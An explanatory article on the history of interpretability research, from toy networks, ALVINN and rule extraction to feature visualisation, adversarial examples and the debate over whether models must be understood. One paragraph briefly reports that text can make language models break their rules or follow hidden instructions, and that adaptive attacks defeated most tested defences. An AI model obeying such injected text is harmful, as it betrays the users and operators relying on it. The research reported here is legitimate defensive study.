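# Opening the black box of deep learning: why researchers wanted to understand trained networks, what they tried and what they found

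## What a trained neural network is and why it is called a black box

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. The input numbers might represent the brightness of the points in a photograph, and the output numbers how well each of a thousand labels fits it. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation and supply examples with known answers. A training procedure then sets the adjustable numbers in the calculation, so no programmer writes the rule that links input to output. A deep network has many successive layers of calculation, and deep learning means training such networks. In the 2010s it became the leading technique for recognising images and speech, and the chatbots of the 2020s also use it.

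"Black box" is an engineers' term from the 1940s for a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how it gets from one to the other. The term is slightly odd for a neural network, because anyone who has a copy can read every number inside, but people lack an account of what the numbers do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to training, in which people specify how these systems learn but not what they learn.

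### Neurons, weights and training

The unit of the calculation is the neuron, which computes one number from several others. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number that fixes how strongly that input counts, and adds up the products and a constant. A common last step replaces a negative sum by zero and leaves a positive one alone, which in symbols is max(0, sum). The resulting number is the neuron's activation. A very small example, Network A, has two inputs, x1 and x2:

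- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

The neurons h1 and h2 form a hidden layer, a layer between input and output, and y is the output. If both inputs are 1, then h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 0, so the hidden layer's list of activations is (2, 1). For inputs of 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, a function logicians call "exclusive or". A deep network adds more layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a network of depth n is f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))), where each function turns one list of numbers into the next.

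Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the correct answer as a single number, the error. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, how quickly the error would rise or fall if that weight increased. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats these steps with more examples.

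Suppose training has brought Network A nearly to its final state, but the weight on h2 is −1.5 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while the right answer is 0. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 0.25, and its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from the weight changes it to −1.6, which reduces the output to 0.4 and the error to 0.16. More such steps bring the weight ever closer to −2. The other three inputs don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero for all of them.

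*Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the error as a hilly landscape over all possible settings of the weights. Training moves downhill until it reaches a place where the error is low on average. In Network A the landscape has a handful of dimensions, but the paper says a typical system of 2015 might have hundreds of millions of weights and a similar number of labelled examples. The procedure keeps changes that lower the error, and nothing in it favours weights whose role a person could put into words.

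### Image networks and language models

An image network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour picture 224 points wide and 224 high has three numbers for each point, or 150,528 in total. In a convolutional network, the usual design of the 2010s, each neuron in the first layer receives only a small patch of the picture. The network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Neurons in the next layer receive small patches of the first layer's activations, and with each further layer a neuron depends on a wider area of the picture. The last layer gives one score for each category, such as "dog" or "school bus", and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

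A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions: for a given token, a head computes how much weight to give each token it can draw on, and adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The rest of the layer is a block of ordinary neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

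h(new) = h(old) + Attention(h(old)) + MLP(h(old) + Attention(h(old))).

Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus the sum of all contributions so far. Researchers can therefore examine the contributions one at a time.

### Same answers, different mechanisms

Network B has the same shape as Network A and different weights:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
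- y = h1 + h2

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The two networks give the same outputs on the four inputs made of zeros and ones, so no test with those inputs can tell them apart. But Network A adds its inputs and responds only to the total, while Network B computes the size of the difference between them. For the input (2, 0), the total is 2, the same as for (1, 1), so Network A gives 0. The difference is also 2, so Network B gives 2. A tester could not have predicted the fifth row from the first four, but could have discovered that the networks work differently by looking at their hidden activations for (1, 1).

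Large networks behave in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small final classifier and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the same kind as those in training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

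A copy that scores near zero on such pairs behaves as if any sentence followed from another that contains all its words, a shortcut that mostly works on the training data. This is inferred from the copy's behaviour, but there is also some evidence from the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that handled word order and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins (regions of low error) of the error landscape. The standard test could not distinguish the two groups.

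In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one image network design 50 times from different random starting weights. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's standard score gave little indication of how it would do on damaged pictures. Ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

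Misleading training data would push every copy of a network towards the same mistake, and engineers could look for the fault in the data. When identically trained copies fail in different ways, the data are compatible with more than one mechanism, and chance determines which one each copy learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

Unlike these experiments, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified the mechanisms themselves, in 30 small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far is odd. This task extends "exclusive or" to longer lists. All 30 networks were 100% accurate. The researchers replaced the activations of a few hidden neurons with those that a different string had produced, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the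 time had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They also constructed two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a fixed delay after any given input have identical probabilities. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the systems, however many trials are run. Recording from a single inner unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Decades earlier, the engineer Claude Shannon had noted that indefinitely many internal structures can give an electrical network the same external behaviour.

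### Three kinds of opacity

In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people call an algorithm opaque. A company may keep its program secret to protect a product or to stop users from gaming it. The code may be open to inspection, but a reader may lack the training to follow it. Or the calculation may be fully visible but too large, and too unlike human reasoning, for anyone to follow. Disclosure solves the first problem and education helps with the second, but neither does much for engineers who built a network, have all its weights and still cannot explain its output. Research on the insides of networks tries to solve this third problem.

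Secrecy can make a trained network even harder to understand. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers need to see and change a model's activations to study its mechanisms, but outsiders often see only its outputs.

LeCun (2016), in an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, noted that recognising a single picture may take billions of operations, each a simple multiplication or addition. A person who checked one operation per second without a break would need almost 32 years for the first billion. Size is only part of the difficulty, since a bank's accounting software also performs billions of operations, and its programmers can explain it because they wrote it in parts, each with a name and a purpose. A trained network comes without such labels. Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 feature for *Nature*, reprinted in Scientific American as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, explained that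 what a network has learned is spread over the strengths of many connections. Even in Network A, the weight −2 makes sense only to someone who knows what h1 and h2 compute.

### What an explanation explains, and whether it is true

A request for an explanation may be about why a network gave one particular output or about how the network works in general. For the input (1, 0), a good answer to the narrower question is that the output is 1 because x1 is 1; if x1 were 0, the output would be 0. This is true of both Network A and Network B, so it doesn't show that their outputs differ at (2, 0). Only a description of the whole calculation shows that difference. Barez and colleagues similarly say that, for large models, methods that score the parts of an input can show which parts influenced an output, but not the computation in between. Studies of circuits, the connected groups of components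 that carry out a step of the computation, also vary in scope and may cover a single query or a capability tested on a set of queries.

An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. The statement that a network "compares its two inputs and gives 1 if they differ" is simple and fits all four familiar inputs. It describes how Network B works, but Network A gives the same results without comparing anything. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

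Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations can measure only how plausible they are, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

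Researchers have had to use indirect tests, which bring their own assumptions. One assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found in existing work is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. This test can reject a correct explanation if it covers only a limited set of inputs. For networks A and B, a method that correctly described one as adding and the other as subtracting would fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different indirect tests can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies and so must be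 wrong on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

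## Up to 2014: early attempts to look inside, and what the first deep networks showed

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive. A person steered for about four minutes while a camera filmed the road, and training adjusted the weights until the network's output matched the driver's steering. The network then steered on its own. On one trip the vehicle swerved so sharply at a bridge that the person on board had to grab the wheel. Pomerleau traced the failure to particular weights, which few people had done for a network used for a practical task.

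### A network that steered by the grass

The network, ALVINN, was small enough to inspect by eye. It received a camera image of 30 by 32 points, or 960 inputs. Four hidden neurons passed their activations to 30 output neurons, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had 3,960 weights, not counting the constants. Each hidden neuron had one weight for every point of the image, so Pomerleau could draw its weights as a picture of the same shape, with white squares for positive weights and black squares for negative ones.

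In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) used these pictures to explain the swerve. The network had trained on about two miles of highway with grass along the entire left side. In the camera image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle was larger the further left the vehicle was, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. The weights from the upper corners were therefore large, while those from the centre and bottom of the image had little effect. The network swerved on the bridge because there was a concrete barrier in place of the grass.

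He checked this on 180 highway images, 32 of which had a guardrail in place of the grass. On those 32, the average steering error more than doubled. A common remedy, adding random noise to every point of the training images, made the steering worse because the noise hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. Adding noise in the shape of objects worked much better. Three times out of four, the software added a patch of uniform brightness to the training image or recoloured an existing one, usually near the upper corners.

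After this training, the weights from the corners were small, and the network relied mainly on the line at the left edge of its lane. Its best run on the same highway was 21.2 miles, including the bridge, compared with 4.0 miles for the earlier network. Two runs are a small sample, but the weights and the guardrail errors also changed as the diagnosis predicted.

Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes a similar case on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Its hidden neurons detected the ditch much more strongly than the road, and on the way back the ditch was on the left.

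Even with four hidden neurons, some of the pictures were hard to read. One neuron that detected the left edge of the road also had large weights from a column of points at the far right, which Pomerleau called puzzling. So he also showed the network roads at many positions and angles, recorded a hidden neuron's activation for each, and multiplied it by the neuron's weight to the correct output. One neuron's weights suggested that it detected left turns, but this measurement showed that it also helped the vehicle drive straight. On a straight road, its activation and its weight to the correct output were both negative, so their product was positive.

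### Translating networks into rules

Pictures of weights suit networks whose input is an image, such as a view of a road. Many networks of the 1990s instead took in facts about a patient or a strand of DNA, and researchers tried to extract rules from these networks. "Decompositional" methods turn each neuron into a rule and then combine the rules. In Network A from the previous section, if each input is either 0 or 1, h1 is active when x1 or x2 is 1, and h2 is active only when both are. The output is 1 when h1 is active and h2 is not, so the combined rule is "x1 or x2, but not both".

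A neuron with n yes-or-no inputs has 2^n possible input patterns, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) rules out KT, a well-known method of this type, for deep networks because its running time grows exponentially.

"Pedagogical" methods ignore the neurons and learn rules from the network's answers. The best-known example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), designed to produce a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. TREPAN builds one as follows:

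1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's answers. The aim is to copy the network, mistakes included.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single end point, and repeatedly picks the end point where a further question could most improve the copy. The score is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. An end point with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.
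3. It collects at least 1,000 cases for that point. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples in the lower branches, but TREPAN can invent cases that satisfy all the earlier answers and ask the network to label them.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if at least m of n conditions hold. For example, "2 of {a, not b, c}" needs any two of the three. TREPAN adds one condition at a time, with or without raising m, as long as the separation improves.
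5. It stops splitting a branch once it is confident that nearly all cases there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik compared the resulting trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data. All figures are for examples outside the training set.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with network |
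|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Party of US representatives, from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference was not statistically significant on promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins). They also used fewer questions. For protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN trees used 10 on average and the C4.5 trees used 155, although TREPAN's questions were longer.

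*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) shows the kind of tree a doctor would have seen. The tree first checks whether a heart patient meets at least four of ten conditions, including being female, having no chest pain of a certain kind during exercise and having a normal exercise test. If so, it classifies the patient as "okay". Another of the ten conditions is high blood sugar, which is odd to count in a patient's favour. A reader can notice this at once, but cannot tell from the tree whether the network does the same or whether the copying introduced it.

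Agreement between the tree and the network measures only whether their outputs match. They gave different answers for about one promoter sequence in seven, and even perfect agreement would not have shown that they reached their answers in the same way, as Networks A and B illustrate.

### Why rule extraction did not carry over

The networks in Craven and Shavlik's experiments had 13 to 64 inputs and at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 neurons. They wrote that TREPAN scaled well to large networks, which was reasonable in terms of computing time, since the method doesn't require inspecting the neurons. Craven was more cautious about the trees. He listed as one of TREPAN's limitations that it sometimes failed to find a tree that was both short and a close match to the network.

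These problems are much worse with images. A reader can understand a question such as "is the patient female?" but learns almost nothing from "is point 31,407 brighter than 0.6?" TREPAN also invented cases to put to the network, using simple models of how often each value of a feature occurs. Craven found that these models missed known dependencies between features in data on telephone faults. Models that treat each point of a photograph separately would produce something like television static, and researchers would learn little about how the network handles photographs from its answers to static.

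Later reviews suggest that there were still few methods for extracting rules from deep networks. Hailesilassie's *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reported little work on them. According to *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), methods that combined the two approaches either assumed a single hidden layer or needed control over how the network was trained. Most of the methods reviewed in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) were for networks with at most three hidden layers.

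In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried to copy an image network into a decision tree. Each question in the tree compares the whole image with a learned pattern that a person can look at, and the tree classifies an image after eight questions. On handwritten digits, the network was 99.21% accurate. A tree trained on the data alone reached 94.45%. One trained with the help of the network's answers reached 96.76%, but still made about four times as many errors as the network. On a harder set of printed letters, the network reached 95.9% and the tree 81.0%.

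Frosst and Hinton thought it wise to stop trying to understand hidden neurons one by one. They argued that a neuron in a middle layer affects the output only in combination with all the others in its layer, and that a network's decisions may depend on a very large number of weak regularities. By then, other researchers had been studying individual neurons in deep networks for several years and had found more than one would expect from this argument.

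### The 2012 ImageNet contest

A contest in recognising photographs prompted this work. Entrants in 2012 trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, taken from a large collection called ImageNet. A system could name five categories for each test picture, and its answer counted as wrong if none of them was correct. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3% for the winning entry. The runner-up, which used older techniques, had 26.2%.

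The winning design, later known as AlexNet, had eight layers of adjustable weights. It had about 60 million weights, some 15,000 times as many as ALVINN and too many for anyone to lay out and read. The first layer's weights could still be read as small pictures, mostly of edges and patches of colour, because its neurons connect directly to the image. Neurons in deeper layers connect to other neurons, so researchers needed a way to relate them to the pixels.

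### Pictures of what a neuron detects

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran a network backwards to show which pattern in a photograph had excited a particular neuron. They passed the photograph through the network, chose a neuron and set every other activation in its layer to zero. Then they undid the layers one at a time until they reached the pixels. Where the network had kept only the largest activation in a small neighbourhood, they put that value back in its original position, which they had recorded when the photograph passed through the network. They then replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's weights in reverse.

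For each set of neurons that shared the same weights, they made backward projections from the nine photographs that activated it most strongly. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges between colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things like dogs' faces, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. The nine photographs for one set in layer 5 had little in common, but the backward projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

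The pictures also revealed a flaw in AlexNet's design. Its first layer had learned very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and its second layer showed artefacts because the first sampled the image only at every fourth point. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's patches from 11 by 11 points to 7 by 7 and sampled at every second point. The error of a single network fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. Researchers had also found and fixed a fault in ALVINN by looking inside it, but that fault was in what the network had learned rather than in its design.

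A backward projection depends on the photograph it starts from. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead searched for the image that a network would score highest for a given category, building on earlier work by Erhan and colleagues. If S(I) is the category's score for an image I, they looked for the image that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of all the pixel values and λ is a small constant. Without the second term, the search could raise the score indefinitely by making the pixels more extreme. The method is training turned around: the weights stay fixed, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel. For a neuron connected directly to the pixels with weights w, and no other step, S(I) is the sum of each weight times its pixel, and a little calculus gives the answer I = w/(2λ). In other words, the preferred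 image is a picture of the weights, just like Pomerleau's. For deeper neurons there is no such formula, so the search starts from a blank image and improves it in small steps.

The results were ghostly but often recognisable, with several overlapping geese or dumbbells in odd colours. The same paper used the gradient to mark which pixels of a given photograph mattered most for its label, producing an early saliency map. Frosst and Hinton objected that a preferred image is only one of many inputs that could excite a neuron equally, so it does not describe the whole range.

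Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked what a whole layer retains. They took a photograph, recorded the layer's activations Φ₀ and threw the photograph away. Starting from noise, they then looked for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) is the list of activations that x produces and R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Reconstructions from the early layers were close to the original photograph. From the last layers came several different images, with the right parts in the wrong places or repeated, all of which the layer treated as nearly the same. Some of the realism comes from R, which favours smooth pictures whatever the network does. And the fact that a layer preserves a detail doesn't mean that later layers use it.

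In 2015, Google engineers brought these ideas to a wide public with DeepDream, a program that changes an ordinary picture to strengthen whatever a chosen neuron or layer already responds to, then repeats the process on the result. Scientific American describes birds emerging from faces and buildings, and reports that the program went viral within days of its release. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which presented the technique, also used it to check what a network had learned. The generated images of dumbbells included a muscular arm. The training images had evidently shown few dumbbells without one, and the network had learned the arm as part of the object, much as ALVINN had learned the grass as part of the road.

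Researchers inspected networks that read text in a similar way. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. All of this work was slow and manual, and it covered only selected neurons, leaving open what the others did. Later work on feature visualization, from 2017, made the pictures much clearer and the search more systematic.

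### Tiny changes that flip a label

While some groups were finding dogs' faces and birds in these networks, others found behaviour that was hard to square with them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for a change r that minimises

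c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The loss is the usual training error, calculated as if l were correct, and the constant c sets how much the size of the change counts. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network. Altered pictures of a school bus, a temple and other things looked the same as before to a person, and AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

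Small adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits reduced accuracy more than much larger random changes did. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Networks with a different design or different training examples also misclassified many of the adversarial images, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

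*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that tiny changes to an input can fool a network because their effects add up. Suppose a neuron receives all 150,528 numbers of a colour picture, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, adds 0.0001 each time to the neuron's weighted sum, or about 15 in total. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.04. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore change the sum nearly 400 times as much as random noise of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation explains why they can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a change nobody can see.

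In a less noticed part of the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a single neuron with those that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons from the same layer. The two sets looked equally meaningful. If that is right, a set of similar-looking images for one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network's calculation.

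### Patterns that look like nothing

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reversed Szegedy's experiment by looking for images that mean nothing to people but that a network labels with great confidence. Their evolutionary search started with random images, changed them at random, and kept a changed image whenever the network placed it in any category with more confidence than the best previous image for that category.

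A network for handwritten digits classified images resembling static as each of the digits with 99.99% confidence within 50 rounds of the search. On ImageNet, the median confidence over the 1,000 categories was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, although 45 categories had images at 99% or more. A version of the search that produced regular shapes and stripes reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. The network labelled a pattern of black and yellow stripes a "school bus" and wiggly lines a "starfish".

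Yellow and black stripes may fool the network because they are enough to tell a school bus from the 999 other things it was trained to recognize. Training doesn't require it to check for wheels or windows, and it has no label for "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues tried adding one by retraining the ImageNet network with the fooling images as an extra category. A new search for fooling images then reached a median confidence of only about 12%. This didn't work for handwritten digits, where each retrained network was as easy to fool as the last.

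These results also affect how to interpret preferred images. Simonyan's method and the evolutionary search both look for images that score highly, and differ mainly in which images they favour along the way. Such a search can end in static that the network classifies with 99.99% confidence, so a recognisable goose depends partly on the penalties and starting points that researchers chose, as well as on the network.

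### Real patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples arise because networks learn features that help classify images but that small changes to an image can disrupt. For several years, most researchers had instead treated adversarial examples as a defect caused by too little data or by quirks of high-dimensional spaces. The paper considers two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst small change allowed to each image. Networks will learn features that are useful but not robustly useful, because training rewards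 only usefulness.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They chose a random category for each training picture, changed the picture imperceptibly until a network assigned it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had no connection with their labels, so the new network must have learned from the imperceptible changes, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

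Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year that some adversarial examples are "just bugs, too". He constructed changes that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing that helps it with ordinary photographs. The earlier experiment therefore shows that invisible regularities exist and that networks use them, but not that they account for every adversarial example.

This result is a problem for anyone trying to explain networks, because the patterns in the CIFAR-10 experiment predict the label well but people can't see them. When Pomerleau found that ALVINN was relying on grass, by contrast, anyone could see that grass was a poor guide to the road. An explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers may be easy to follow because it leaves out part of what the network used.

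Networks still have this weakness. The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout training and teach it the right labels for the altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) raised the best accuracy under a standard attack on CIFAR-10 to about 74%. Networks could by then classify unaltered pictures with close to 100% accuracy. Language models have a related weakness, in that some text can get them to break their rules or follow instructions hidden in a document. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all such attacks. By adapting the attack to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

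## 2015 to 2017: the arguments for and against having to understand networks

The early experiments showed that researchers could learn something about a network by looking inside it, and that networks could fail in ways people found bizarre. The experiments did not settle whether anyone had to understand a network before using it, and doctors, physicists, lawyers and engineers argued about this between 2015 and 2017. Those who thought understanding was necessary gave four main reasons: accurate models can have hidden, dangerous errors, scientists want more than correct answers, people deserve reasons for decisions about them, and builders cannot foresee how a system will fail if they do not understand it. Their opponents replied that people already rely on brains and medicines whose workings nobody can explain.

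### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case is a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger, so that the hospital could treat the others at home. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, neural networks were right more often than any other method the team tried. But another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was to send patients with asthma home.

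Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. The hospital's policy was to put pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that if such a model helped decide who gets treatment, these patients would receive less of it, and the pattern would no longer hold.

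An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die when treated in intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of all other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would give asthma patients a 5% risk, lower than the 11% for everyone else. It would pass a test on other patients from the same hospital, because those with asthma also had intensive care and 5% of them died. But if the hospital relied on the model and sent the next 100 asthma patients home, about 20 would die instead of 5.

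The argument that people drew from the case runs as follows:

1. A model learns whatever predicts the outcome in its training data, including patterns that exist only because of how people acted at the time.
2. Testing the model on more data of the same kind does not reveal which patterns these are.
3. People who can read the model can recognise some of them.
4. So where lives are at stake, nobody should use a model that people cannot read.

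The Pittsburgh team judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method in which each fact about a patient raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third depends on what the reader already knows. The doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted their training, but if the rule had concerned some obscure blood measurement, they might have taken it for a discovery. Caruana and colleagues also inferred that the networks must have learned the rule because the rule-learning program had, and no one found it inside the networks themselves. They were probably right, and a tester could have checked without looking inside a network, by giving it the same patient's record with and without asthma and comparing the two answers. But only someone who already suspected that the network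 was mishandling asthma would think to run that test, whereas a readable model also shows patterns that nobody thought to ask about.

Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it does harm too, because it misjudges more of the other patients. Some customers willingly accept the lower accuracy. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. According to Nautilus, the company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

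### What scientists want from a network

Doctors wanted to understand a model to catch its mistakes, but for some scientists even a model without mistakes would fall short. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, told Castelvecchi in the feature that Scientific American reprinted that he was not satisfied with telling cats from dogs, and that a scientist wants to be able to say what the difference is. Michael Tyka, a co-creator of DeepDream, complained in the same feature that the knowledge gets baked into the network "rather than into us".

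They start from the premise that science tries to establish how things work, in a form that people can state, check and build on. A network can predict correctly without giving anyone such an explanation, so even a perfectly accurate network may leave a scientific question unanswered.

Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, illustrated this with an imaginary case. A network trains on old mammograms, labelled by whether each woman later developed breast cancer. It then classifies an apparently healthy woman's tissue as cancerous, because it has detected a sign of future cancer unknown to doctors. Women who carry a genetic variant that greatly increases their risk already find it hard to decide whether to have a breast removed as a precaution. This woman would have to decide without knowing what her risk factor was, however accurate the network's predictions had been.

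The asthma case complicates this, because Vedaldi's network might have found either a real change in the tissue or some trace of the scanners used at clinics that treat high-risk women. Both would predict cancer in the old records, but only the tissue change would tell biologists anything about the disease. An explanation of the network would show researchers where to look, but they would still have to do the biology. Lipton similarly argues that the associations models learn need not be causal, and that reading the models can at best give scientists hypotheses to test.

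Physicists at CERN had used large networks since the 1990s to reconstruct the paths of particles after collisions, apparently without much harm to physics. They used the networks as instruments and wanted only the paths, not the method the networks used to find them. Innocente's complaint is strongest when a network has learned something about nature that scientists do not know.

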